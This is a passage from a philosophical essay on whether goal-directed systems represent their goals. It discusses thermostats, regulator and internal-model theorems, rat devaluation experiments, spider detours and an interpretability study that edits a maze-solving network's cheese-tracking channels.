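But even if Bechtel is right that the arms represent the engine's speed, they represent its current speed, not the desired one. Van Gelder's computational governor compares the measured speed with the desired speed, which is a separate quantity. Watt's governor makes no such comparison. The speed at which the engine settles depends on the weight of the arms, the length of the linkage, the steam pressure and the load.

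Ward concludes that the angle of the arms doesn't have directive content about the valve, because the arms can move the valve in only one way. Even if it did, that content would be about how far the valve should open, not how fast the engine should run. So Watt's governor could represent the present state of what it controls, and regulate it, without representing a goal.

### Finding a goal by changing it

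Someone might reply that the desired speed is in the linkage, because shortening or lengthening the linkage changes the speed at which the engine settles. This suggests that, in general, a system's goal is wherever a change would alter the outcome the system pursues. This test would put the goal of Flint's robot in its memory. The test looks practical because we can apply it without first having a theory of content.

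The test works well at first on a thermostat with integral control, which removes the error that proportional control leaves. Turning the dial from 20 to 22 raises the final temperature by two degrees, but fitting a more powerful heater doesn't change it, as long as the system stays stable. By this test, the goal is in the dial and not in the heater.

However, it also finds the goal in the sensor. With the dial at *r* and a sensor that reads *b* degrees too high, the room settles at *r* − *b*, so a sensor that reads two degrees too high cools the room as much as turning the dial down by two degrees. But we would naturally say that turning the dial changes what the thermostat is aiming at, while the faulty sensor makes it miss. The cell has a similar ambiguity, because we can double its level of X by doubling μ or by halving θ, the strength of its response to X.

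We could try to exclude the sensor by looking for the last point between sensing and heating at which a change would shift the final temperature, but this doesn't pick out the dial either. A fault that added two degrees to the calculated difference between setting and reading would also warm the room by two degrees, and it would occur after the dial's input. Under proportional control, even a more powerful heater can shift the final temperature, by bringing the room closer to the setting.

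We can better distinguish the sensor from the dial by looking at what else each change affects. Suppose the same sensor also controls an alarm that sounds when the room falls below 5 °C. If the sensor reads two degrees too high, the room is cooler than it should be, and the alarm doesn't sound until the room falls below 3 °C. Turning the dial doesn't affect the alarm. This suggests that the faulty sensor has altered information about how things are, which both the heating and the alarm use, while the dial has altered something that only the heating uses.

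People give us much more evidence of this kind. If a friend persuades the woman that her husband's keys are hers, she may come home with the wrong keys. We can tell that her goal hasn't changed, because she will start looking again when they fail to open her desk. A simple thermostat has no alarm, and nothing else it does would reveal a mistake, so we can say that its sensor is wrong only if we know that the sensor's function is to register the temperature of the room.

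### Function, goals and content

If the content of a state depends on its function, we need to know what functions depend on. Three claims, each plausible by itself, form a circle:

1. A state has its content because of its function.
2. A part or state has its function because it contributes to a goal of the system.
3. A system has a goal because one of its states has that goal as its content.

Millikan accepts something like claim 1, Boorse and Nagel accept claim 2, and Okasha leans towards claim 3. Someone who accepted all three as complete explanations would explain nothing, because she would need to know what a state represents before she could say what it represents.

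Millikan avoids the circle by denying claim 2. She bases functions on history, so she can explain functions first, then content, and then, if she chooses, goals. The drawback is that the woman's accidental duplicate has no thought of the keys. The dial's function also depends partly on what engineers and householders wanted, so on this view its content depends partly on their goals. The explanation isn't circular as long as those goals rest on natural selection or learning.

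This problem is less serious for Shea, because on his theory learning can establish new functions after even a short period of interaction with the world. The duplicate would start with no content of the kind his theory describes but could soon acquire some. Yet the outcomes he starts from are already rather like goals, since systems reach them robustly and the systems' past success in reaching them helps to explain why they still do. If we call these outcomes goals, systems have goals before they have representations, and representations explain how some systems achieve their goals.

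Nagel denies claim 3 because he explains goals by plasticity and persistence. This allows goals to come before representations, but it brings back the problems of the marble in the bowl and the cat at an empty mousehole. Tugby also denies claim 3, but avoids the problem of the cat only by treating goal-directedness as a power that we can't define in terms of behaviour.

Barandiaran and Rama also deny claim 2, but they do so by explaining functions through self-maintenance, and they hope to build a theory of meaning on that basis. Their example is a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget studied in infants. An infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place may reach for it there again after watching someone hide it in another. On their account, the mistake is a breakdown of coordination between the infant's own goals and habits of movement, so we can call it a mistake without consulting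 her evolutionary history. A drawback is that a thermostat's dial has no content of its own on this account, because a thermostat doesn't maintain itself.

Ward's test concerns what a state causes, so it doesn't require an account of function. But it doesn't easily distinguish failing at one goal from succeeding at another. If brain damage made a monkey reach two centimetres to the left of every object, using whatever movement was needed, the state responsible would seem, by this test, to represent reaching to the left. Ward notes that one could instead require the state to have the *function* of bringing about the outcome. We could then say that the monkey was failing to grasp the object, but we would again need to know where the function came from.

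Burge doesn't try to explain content in other terms. He thinks representation needs no such explanation because it is already central to a successful science, the psychology of perception. This is a reasonable answer to someone who doubts that there are any representations, but it is less useful for the thermostat, since engineers can explain everything the dial does without deciding whether it represents 20 °C.

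## Do theorems about internal models show that goals are represented?

A mathematical proof could make some of these disputes about content less pressing. If nothing could keep a room at 20 °C without containing some kind of model, we would have a reason to look for one in anything that regulates well, whatever we thought about thermostat dials. Researchers in cybernetics, control theory and AI have proved several results that seem to have this form, but they mean different things by "model". Also, a model of how the world works doesn't by itself represent a goal.

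### The good regulator theorem

The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby wanted to show in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) that regulation requires making a model, which most people had thought optional. They expected the result to apply to brains, which would have to learn by modelling their surroundings.

In their set-up, the state of a system and the response of a regulator together determine an outcome. Suppose that the state is the weather, the response is what a house's equipment does, and the outcome is how the house feels:

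| | Freezing | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric heater | comfortable | hot | hot |
| Gas fire | comfortable | hot | hot |
| Nothing | cold | comfortable | hot |
| Air conditioner | cold | cold | comfortable |
| Industrial cooler | cold | cold | cold |

Conant and Ashby begin with a set of good outcomes, an idea they credit to Sommerhoff, who also published an early version of the system-property view. But their proof replaces this set with a measure of how much the outcome varies, its entropy:

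H = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it is higher the more evenly the probability is spread over different outcomes. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if no other regulator would produce a lower entropy.

Suppose the three kinds of weather are equally common. A regulator does nothing in mild weather and runs the air conditioner in hot weather. On freezing days it uses the electric heater half the time and does nothing the other half. The house is comfortable on five days in six and cold on the other, so the outcome has an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator used the heater on every freezing day, the entropy would be zero. The general proof relies on the same kind of improvement. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it can lower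 the entropy by favouring whichever is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state.

An optimal regulator needn't always give the same response to the same state, though. The electric heater and the gas fire have the same effects, so a regulator that tosses a coin between them on freezing days does just as well as one that always uses the heater. Conant and Ashby accept this, but they call such regulators unnecessarily complex and set them aside. They call a regulator a model if its response is a function of the system's state, as it is in the simplest optimal regulators. So they have proved that the simplest optimal regulators are models, which is less than they claim in their title.

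It also takes very little to be a model in this sense. If the industrial cooler runs every day, the house is always cold, so the entropy is zero. The cooler's response is a constant function of the weather, which is enough for it to count as an optimal regulator and a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues object to the theorem on these grounds in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

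The cooler also shows that the proof leaves out the goal. If entropy is the standard, a house that is always cold is as well regulated as one that is always comfortable. We can exclude the cooler by restoring the set of good outcomes, but then we have supplied the goal ourselves, and the proof doesn't imply that any part of the regulator corresponds to it.

### Keeping information for an unknown task

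Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that Conant and Ashby in effect let the regulator observe the whole state of the system, so it has no need to reconstruct that state. He therefore gives the regulator an observation that may leave it uncertain about the state, and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then responds identically to any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the system's possible states. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends a result of this kind to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

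Such a regulator behaves as if it first worked out the probabilities and then chose a response. It might not actually do this, because a fixed list of responses to observations would produce the same behaviour. To show that the regulator must contain a model, Wentworth adds a delay. The regulator keeps some information from an observation and receives its task only later.

For example, suppose a woman hears a forecast in the morning that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 10, 40 or 60 per cent. She wants to write herself the shortest note that will let her make the right decision in the evening. An umbrella is worth packing if the chance of rain is above 50 per cent, and a picnic is worth preparing if it is below 20. If she knows that she will only have to decide about the umbrella, her note needs only to distinguish 60 per cent from the other two forecasts. But if she won't learn until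 the evening which of the two she must decide about, the note must distinguish all three.

Wentworth's theorem generalises this. Suppose the possible tasks are varied enough that, whenever two observations support different probabilities, the best response differs in at least one task. An optimal regulator must then keep different information after the two observations, because otherwise it would respond identically in that task. If it also keeps no more information than it needs, it must keep the same information after observations that support the same probabilities. The information it keeps therefore corresponds exactly to the probabilities.

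This is a better candidate for a representation than anything in the original theorem, because the woman uses her note when the forecast is no longer available, and the note can mislead her. But the theorem depends on storage being limited. If she has plenty of paper, she can copy out the whole weather report and work out the chance of rain when she needs it. The theorem also depends on the regulator being optimal, which few animals are.

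Even when all the conditions hold, the note is about rain. It doesn't record whether she is to prepare a picnic, and it has to cover all three forecasts because she doesn't know that yet. A regulator must store more about the world when the tasks it might face are more varied, but this information doesn't specify which task it will pursue.

### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a different reason to expect controllers to contain models. In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle for linear systems. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances must contain something that generates the same pattern of change as those disturbances.

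The room with integral control illustrates this. Its controller holds it at exactly 20 °C in constant weather, but leaves it slightly too cold if the outside temperature keeps falling by c degrees per hour. We can remove this error by letting a second stored quantity, v, help to control how fast the heating, u, changes:

du/dt = k(20 − T) + v, and dv/dt = m(20 − T).

If k is greater than m and both are positive, v settles at c and the error disappears. The heating then keeps rising at the right rate without any further correction. The controller has an internal model of the weather in the sense that, left to itself, it changes in step with the weather.

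*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines a more general version, in which systems move from state to state in steps. The environment changes by itself and disturbs the plant (the engineers' term for whatever the controller acts on, such as the room). The controller responds to the plant. Somebody specifies a set of target states. Two assumptions are that the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there, wherever it starts, and that the controller no longer responds to the plant once this has happened.

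Baltieri and colleagues say that one system models another if a function maps each state of the modelled system to a state of the model, covers every state of the model, and respects how both systems change. For systems that change by themselves, the last condition means that moving the modelled system on one step and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then moving the model on one step. The days of the week model the calendar in this sense, because moving on a day and then looking up the weekday gives the same answer as looking up the weekday and then moving on one.

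These assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including itself, once the system is on target. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the function that maps the system's state to the controller's state just picks out the controller's part of the whole state.

To show that the controller models the *environment*, the usual version must also assume that, once the system is on target, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to motivate, and it can fail in a house with two heaters. Suppose each heater has its own integral controller, and it is 0 °C outside. The heaters must together supply 20 degrees per hour, but they might supply 10 each, or 15 and 5, depending on how they started. The house is perfectly regulated in either case, but the weather doesn't determine the state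 of the controllers, so no function maps the weather to that state.

Baltieri and colleagues also consider it a strong assumption that the controller stops responding to the plant. If random draughts keep pushing the room away from 20 °C, the controller has to keep responding to hold the temperature within a margin of that value. The principle is a sound guide for an engineer who wants to cancel a known kind of disturbance completely, but it gives much less reason to expect a model in an animal that only has to keep its temperature roughly constant in a noisy environment.

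The regulation problem includes the set of target states from the start. If we turn the dial from 20 to 22, the heating settles at 22 − T_out instead of 20 − T_out, where T_out is the outside temperature. It tracks constant weather just as well as before, so the controller has an internal model of the weather whichever temperature we choose. We also can't work out the target from the output alone. Heating of 20 degrees per hour could mean that the dial is at 20 and it is 0 °C outside, or that the dial is at 22 and it is 2 °C outside.

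### Beliefs that fit a regulator

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that perform tasks without any apparent model. These agents seem to contradict the idea that every good regulator is a model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that covers such agents, by asking when an observer can consistently interpret a system as having beliefs.

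Suppose a thermostat controls the heater in a room whose temperature is always a whole number of degrees. In each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. After each step, the sensor reports "cold" at 19 °C or below, "middle" at 20 °C, and "warm" at 21 °C or above. The thermostat turns the heater on after "cold", turns it off after "warm", and leaves it as it is after "middle".

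The observer first chooses a good set, which consists of the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. Suppose these are all the states in which the room is between 19 and 21 °C, whether the heater is on or off. Not every good state leads to another. If the room is at 19 °C and the heater is off, the next temperature is 18. Virgo and colleagues therefore define a regulating set as a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. Here the regulating set contains four states, which follow one another in a cycle:

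on at 19 → on at 20 → off at 21 → off at 20 → on at 19.

An agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. We attribute beliefs to it by looking at which states of the environment occur with each state of the agent in the regulating set. When the heater is on, the room is at 19 or 20 °C, so we interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at one of those temperatures. When the heater is off, we interpret it as believing that the room is at 20 or 21 °C.

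These beliefs change as a reasoner's would. If the thermostat believes that the room is at 19 or 20 °C and heats it for one step, it should expect 20 or 21. If the sensor then reports "warm", only 21 remains. The thermostat turns the heater off, and its new belief, 20 or 21, includes 21. If the sensor reports "middle", only 20 remains, but the heater stays on and the new belief is 19 or 20. The definition permits this loss of information because a consistent belief need only include every possibility that the evidence leaves open.

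In general, write R for the regulating set, G for the good set, x for a state of the agent and y for a state of the environment. The agent's beliefs and goals are

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R} and φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}.

The proof mostly restates the definitions. The system never leaves R if and only if the agent's beliefs are consistent, meaning that whenever its current belief allows a state of the environment, its next belief allows the state that follows. R lies inside G if and only if every y in ψ(x) is also in φ(x), meaning that the agent always believes its goal is satisfied. R is non-empty if and only if at least one state of the agent has a belief that some state of the environment could satisfy. So every good regulator has a model in this sense.

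The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is in one of the states it can hold it in. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and think we needn't take it seriously. We could say the same about the constant heater in the room with iced pipes. It senses nothing and does the same thing in every weather, so we could only attribute one unchanging belief to it. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change as she finds clues and rules out suspects. Many of the simple agents that seemed to be counterexamples fall between the doorstop and the detective, and the theorem covers them because it doesn't require a model to do much.

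Virgo and colleagues require even less of goals than of beliefs. The beliefs have to be consistent with how the environment works, but φ only restates the good set and has no such condition. If we decide that anything between 18 and 22 °C is good enough, the thermostat's "goal" changes even though nothing in the thermostat does. The same four states still form a regulating set, and the thermostat's beliefs stay the same. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the observer supplies the good set.

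### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that succeeds at enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. Their theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals in the same environment, unlike a thermostat, which has one task. The result challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations because the world is its own best model.

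They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent has at least two actions and can see which state it is in. At each step it receives a goal and the history so far, and chooses an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate.

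Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They extract it by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We could ask the robot to push the door ten times, returning to it after each push, and to make sure *either* that it opens at most r times *or* that it opens more than r times. The robot's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing. After that, the result depends only on the door.

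If the door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, the chance that it opens at most six times in ten pushes is about 35 per cent, and the chance that it opens at most seven times is about 62 per cent. An optimal robot will therefore choose "more than r" when r is six and "at most r" when r is seven. We can infer from where it switches that the probability is about 0.7. We can similarly infer how likely a gambler thinks a horse is to win from the bets she accepts.

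For an agent that succeeds at goals up to depth n, the error in an estimated probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.7 and the failure rate is 10 per cent, the bound is about 0.22 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. But such an agent can be ignorant of rare events. If something happens once in a hundred attempts, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the event's probability, so the agent needn't know that it ever happens.

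Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about failure rates. The method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This makes the result more credible for imperfect agents, though the environment was very small.

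The result doesn't hold for short-sighted agents, whose goals must all be achieved by their first action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If the robot always pushes the left door rather than the right one, the left door might open 90 per cent of the time or 5 per cent, as long as the right one opens no more often. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't work out any useful limits on the probabilities from the behaviour of such an agent, even an optimal one.

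*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin for every either-or goal would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but we could learn nothing from its choices.

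Cifuentes also shows that the agent needn't be able to see which state it is in. Suppose the robot has no working sensors. It can still wander at random, and because it can reach every place from every other, it will eventually push the door ten times. To succeed at the either-or goals as often as possible, it only has to choose the right alternative at the start, which requires knowing how often the door opens. It could achieve its goal without being able to tell that it had. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if we state the goals in terms of what the robot observes, and that it might fail if the robot had to hurry.

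The robot without sensors is quite unlike the woman looking for her keys, who stops when she finds them. The robot shows that a system can know how the world works and succeed in it without monitoring its own success. Tomasello treats such monitoring as part of agency.

Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. A large enough table could list an action for every history and goal, like the table that plays noughts and crosses. We could extract the probabilities from the actions it lists for either-or goals, although the table never calculates anything. Brooks could accept that the table contains this information but deny that the information amounts to a representation. Constructing the table requires the same information, however, so the theorem still counts against the hope of building a general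 agent that doesn't have to learn how the world works.

### What a theorem about goals would have to assume

All these theorems are about models of the world, and in each the standard of success comes from outside the proof. Richens and colleagues come closest to putting the goal inside the agent, since their agent has to respond differently to different goals. But the agent receives its goal again at every step, so it never has to remember the goal.

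Richens and colleagues describe their result as one of three related tasks. Planning starts with an environment and a goal and works out a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Their own method starts with a policy and its goals and works out the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an environment and a policy and works out the goal. This third task is the obvious place to look for a theorem about goals, but it requires us to know how the environment works and to assume that the agent's policy is optimal. Even then, they say, we can fully determine the goal only if we know the optimal policy in several environments. For example, if a rat's cheese and water are both on the left, we can't tell which it is after when it turns left.

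Working out a goal in this way also doesn't show that anything in the agent represents it. The method assumes that the agent has a goal and finds the one that best fits its behaviour. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if she were maximising expected utility, given some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts purely at random, but this wouldn't show that the agent needed them to act that way.

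A more promising approach is to reverse Wentworth's argument, so that the agent learns its task first and its circumstances later. Suppose a woman hears in the morning that she must fetch either her keys from the office or a loaf from the baker's. In the evening she finds out which roads are closed, and has only a note from that morning to go on. If the best routes to the office and the baker's differ for at least one pattern of closures, the note has to distinguish the two errands. Otherwise, under that pattern, she would take the same route for both, which would be wrong for one of them. So if an agent must act optimally, nobody reminds it of its task, and the tasks require different behaviour in some circumstances, it has to keep information about which task it has.

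This would be a theorem about goals, but it would leave two of the earlier problems unsolved. First, the note might read "office", or it might refer her to a list of routes for each pattern of closures without mentioning what she is to fetch. The two notes can be equally short, because she only has to tell two errands apart. To show that the note represents an outcome, we would need a further assumption about how she uses it, or a theory of content. Second, if she might have to fetch her keys or her umbrella from the same office, and the best route is always the same, a note about which way to go needn't distinguish them. The same problem arose with the cat at the mousehole.

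The argument also applies only to systems whose goals can change. Something in a thermostat with a dial has to differ between settings of 20 and 22 if it is to heat the room differently in the same weather. But if the manufacturer fixes every thermostat at 20, or evolution gives a bacterium one resting level of receptor activity, the system doesn't need to store which goal it has. Its single goal can be built into the way all its parts work together, and no argument about storing information will show that one of those parts represents it.

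## How can experiments tell whether a goal is represented?

To find out whether a particular system represents its goal, we have to study the system itself. An experiment might show that the system contains information about an outcome, that it uses that information, or that it uses it as a goal. For example, a woman looking for her keys may also know where her umbrella is, but that knowledge doesn't affect her search. Knowing that her desk is locked does affect it, because she doesn't look there, but she isn't trying to bring about a locked desk.

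Experimenters can rarely alter one such state in an animal's brain without affecting the rest, so psychologists instead change what the animal wants or knows and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

### Wanting the food and knowing how to get it

A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food. One explanation, which goes back to Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect (1911), is that the food has strengthened a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so the rat needs no representation of food to press. Another is that the rat presses because it knows that pressing produces food and it wants the food. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, compares these explanations to two ways of switching on a light. Someone may press the switch because she needs light to read by, or automatically on entering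 a dark room. If she does it automatically, she may keep doing it after the switch has broken.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for telling these explanations apart. As Okasha describes them, an animal's action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, and to whether the action causes that outcome. *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls these the desire criterion and the belief criterion. Psychologists in this tradition reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour that meets both, which excludes much of what Mayr and Nagel called goal-directed.

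### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested the first criterion in two experiments. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of food and received another type regardless of what they did. In the first experiment the rats got the two foods on separate days, and in the second the foods strictly alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and the control group an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually produce an aversion by letting the rat eat the food and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill.

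Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing delivered no food. In both experiments, the rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the rats that disliked the free food. A general loss of appetite can't explain this, because both groups had acquired an aversion to a food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were similarly strong.

Because the lever delivered nothing during the test, the rats could not have learned to stop pressing by getting the spoiled food from it. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now unpleasant. The experiment therefore shows that the rats had information about the outcome and used it.

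It is less certain that they used it as a goal. The food tray might remind a rat of the food, and the thought of nasty food might put the rat off whatever it was doing nearby. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found evidence that something like this happens. They trained 16 thirsty rats to earn water by pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, with the order reversed for half the rats. The rats then had one session in which they earned a sugar solution instead. Eight received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar.

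The next day, with no reward available, the immediately injected rats performed the second action less often than the others but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately. Before the test, half of them tasted the sugar again and the other half tasted water. The rats that tasted sugar performed the first action less often than those that tasted water. Tasting the sugar again made no difference to the second action.

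Balleine and colleagues conclude that the action closest to the reward depends partly on a Pavlovian process, in which cues associated with the reward affect behaviour whether or not the animal considers what its action will produce. The earlier action depends on how valuable the animal has found the reward in past experience. If they are right, rats can press less after the food is devalued even if they were not pressing for the sake of the food.

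The opposite inference is also unsafe. The rats that hadn't tasted the sugar since their illness kept performing the first action, but this doesn't show that they weren't trying to get sugar. Suppose a woman falls ill after eating oysters, and the sight of one will now turn her stomach. If she books a table at the same oyster bar before discovering this, she is still booking it in order to eat oysters.

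### Habits that are hard to produce

Rats usually press the lever less after the food is devalued, but they don't stop. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* asks why devaluation should have any effect if the pressing is a habit, and why any pressing should remain if it isn't. It answers that a goal-directed process and a habitual one can influence the same action at once. So it may be better to ask how much a given lever press depends on the rat's representation of the food than whether it does.

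The standard view is that practice shifts the balance towards habit. But according to Nelson, Christopher Adams found in 1980 that after only five days of training, devaluation made no difference to how much rats pressed in a test without food. The same rats pressed less when pressing produced the pellets again, so they had acquired the aversion. Nelson's own experiments suggest that habits form as rats settle into a steady rate of pressing. When he changed the schedule or size of the rewards, rats became sensitive to devaluation again despite long training. They may have retained the information about the outcome all along without it affecting what they did, or they may have relearned it while adjusting to the change.

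The schedule of rewards also seems to matter. On a ratio schedule, which delivers a pellet after every twentieth press on average, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much food. On an interval schedule, which makes a pellet available about once a minute, pressing 20 times a minute yields hardly more food than pressing 10 times. A rat that always presses steadily on an interval schedule therefore has little evidence that its pressing makes a difference, which may be why habits form more readily on interval schedules.

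Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) tested whether goal-directed control grows with training instead of fading, in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*. In their rats, it lasted through extended training and appeared to strengthen. Because they used ratio schedules, the result counts against the idea that repetition alone produces habits, but not against the idea that repetition produces them when the animal stops noticing what its actions achieve. Habits are also difficult to produce in people. De Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts.

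Habits do occur in the laboratory. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats kept pressing a lever at the same rate after the experimenters had given them an aversion to the food reward, and also after they had weakened the link between pressing and reward. The aversion did carry over to the box where the rats pressed the lever, because they ate less of the food there too.

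A single failure to find an effect of devaluation is weaker evidence than finding one, because the aversion might be too slight or the test too insensitive to reveal a small change. The evidence that some of rats' behavior depends on representing the outcome is therefore stronger than the evidence that practice removes this dependence.

### Is the causal criterion too strict?

Experimenters test the second criterion by changing what the action achieves. Nelson describes omission schedules, in which food arrives when the rat doesn't press, and pressing delays or prevents it. A rat that presses because it thinks pressing produces food should stop once it learns otherwise.

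A decline in pressing doesn't prove that the rat has learned this, though. The rat still receives food during the experiment, and the food could strengthen whatever it is doing instead of pressing, such as sniffing in a corner. Thorndike's explanation would then predict the decline too. To rule out his explanation, we would need the rat to adjust sooner than new habits could form, or to show its new knowledge in a test without food.

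*Actions and Habits* connects the two criteria by requiring that the effect of changing the outcome's value depend on the relation between action and outcome. This would exclude a rat that merely dislikes being near a tray that reminds it of nasty food. Moving the reward tests only part of what devaluation tests. Abel and Ho give the example of moving the water in a maze. A thirsty rat values the water as much as before, but running to the old place no longer leads to it.

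Okasha objects that the causal criterion is too demanding, as Peter Carruthers, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had also argued. To reason that if it took a certain action, it would get a certain reward, an animal may need to learn which actions cause which rewards. But it could act on states like beliefs and desires without being able to reason this way.

If a hen can bring a dish of grain nearer only by walking away from it, and she never learns to stop running towards it, she fails the criterion. Yet she might have a representation of the grain that guides her to it by various routes, and be unable to learn this unusual relation. The criterion seems a reasonable way to get strong evidence, but it would exclude too much as a definition of having a goal.

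Okasha prefers to count an animal's behaviour as goal-directed, in the psychologists' sense, when it is so flexible, complex and apparently intelligent that no explanation without such mental states is feasible. He admits that this criterion is vaguer. The candidates he mentions include plovers that pretend to have a broken wing and adjust the performance to a predator's position, and scrub jays that put off hiding food while other birds are watching. But a simpler explanation may seem infeasible only because nobody has thought of it yet.

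### Spiders on a tower and falling circles

Okasha uses the detour of a *Portia* spider as an example of behaviour that only looks planned, and explains it by the spider's rule about horizontal lines. Later experiments make it harder to believe that this rule is the whole explanation. In *The Execution of Planned Detours by Spider-Eating Predators* (2016), Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species from the group of jumping spiders that includes *Portia*. From the top of a tower, a spider could see two boxes, only one of which contained prey. It couldn't leap to either box, and water surrounded the tower's platform, so it had to climb down and take one of two roundabout walkways. Once it left the tower it could no longer see the prey, and sometimes it had to walk past the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

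A rule that used only what the spider could see from the platform would not favour the walkway that led to the prey. The spider must have remembered something from its time on the tower that affected its choice. But it could have remembered only a route or a direction, such as "take the far walkway", without representing the prey at the end of it. To distinguish these possibilities, we could block the chosen walkway and open a new path to the same box. A spider that remembered only which walkway to take would have no reason to use the new path.

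The computer scientist Randall Beer built simulated agents simple enough to analyse completely. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), circles and diamonds fall towards an agent that can move only left and right and detects them with a few rays. An evolutionary algorithm selected small neural networks that made the agent catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. The evolved agent first centres itself under the object, then moves back and forth beneath it, and finally stays or moves away. Beer explains this as the joint behaviour of agent and object over time, without needing to identify a network state that stands for a circle.

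Failing to find an obvious representation is stronger evidence against one here than it would be in a rat, because this network is so small and we can search only part of a rat's brain. But we might still disagree about whether some changing pattern in the network represents the object's shape. The agent would more clearly fail Dickinson's first criterion. Its preference for circles is built into its connections, so nothing it could learn during its life would make it start avoiding them. To change that, Beer would have to rewire it or evolve another agent.

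### A maze network and its cheese

Experimenters can replace an artificial network's internal state directly instead of changing it through training or illness. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this to a network with 3.5 million parameters that guides an agent through mazes. During training, the agent's target, a piece of cheese, always lay near the top right corner. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

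Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. Using three distances in each maze, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, they correctly predicted 82.4 per cent of the time whether the agent would reach the cheese. If they had always predicted that it would, they would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. They conclude that the network has at least two goals, and that circumstances affect which one it pursues.

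They then looked inside the network. About halfway through its calculation there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers clustered where the cheese was. This shows that the network contains information about the cheese's location, which is unsurprising because its input includes the whole maze.

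To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the network uses these channels, mainly for information about the cheese's position.

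When Mini and colleagues set just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. In small mazes, the typical probability of each step along the direct route to the chosen square rose from 0.647 to 0.695, averaged across squares. Moving the real cheese worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it. Whatever they edited, they could not steer the agent to some parts of the maze.

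Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing the network's goal. The experiment shows that the channels help determine where the agent goes. But the edit might have changed the network's information about where the cheese is and left its tendency to go to cheese as it was, just as a faulty sensor changes the temperature a room settles at without changing the thermostat's setting.

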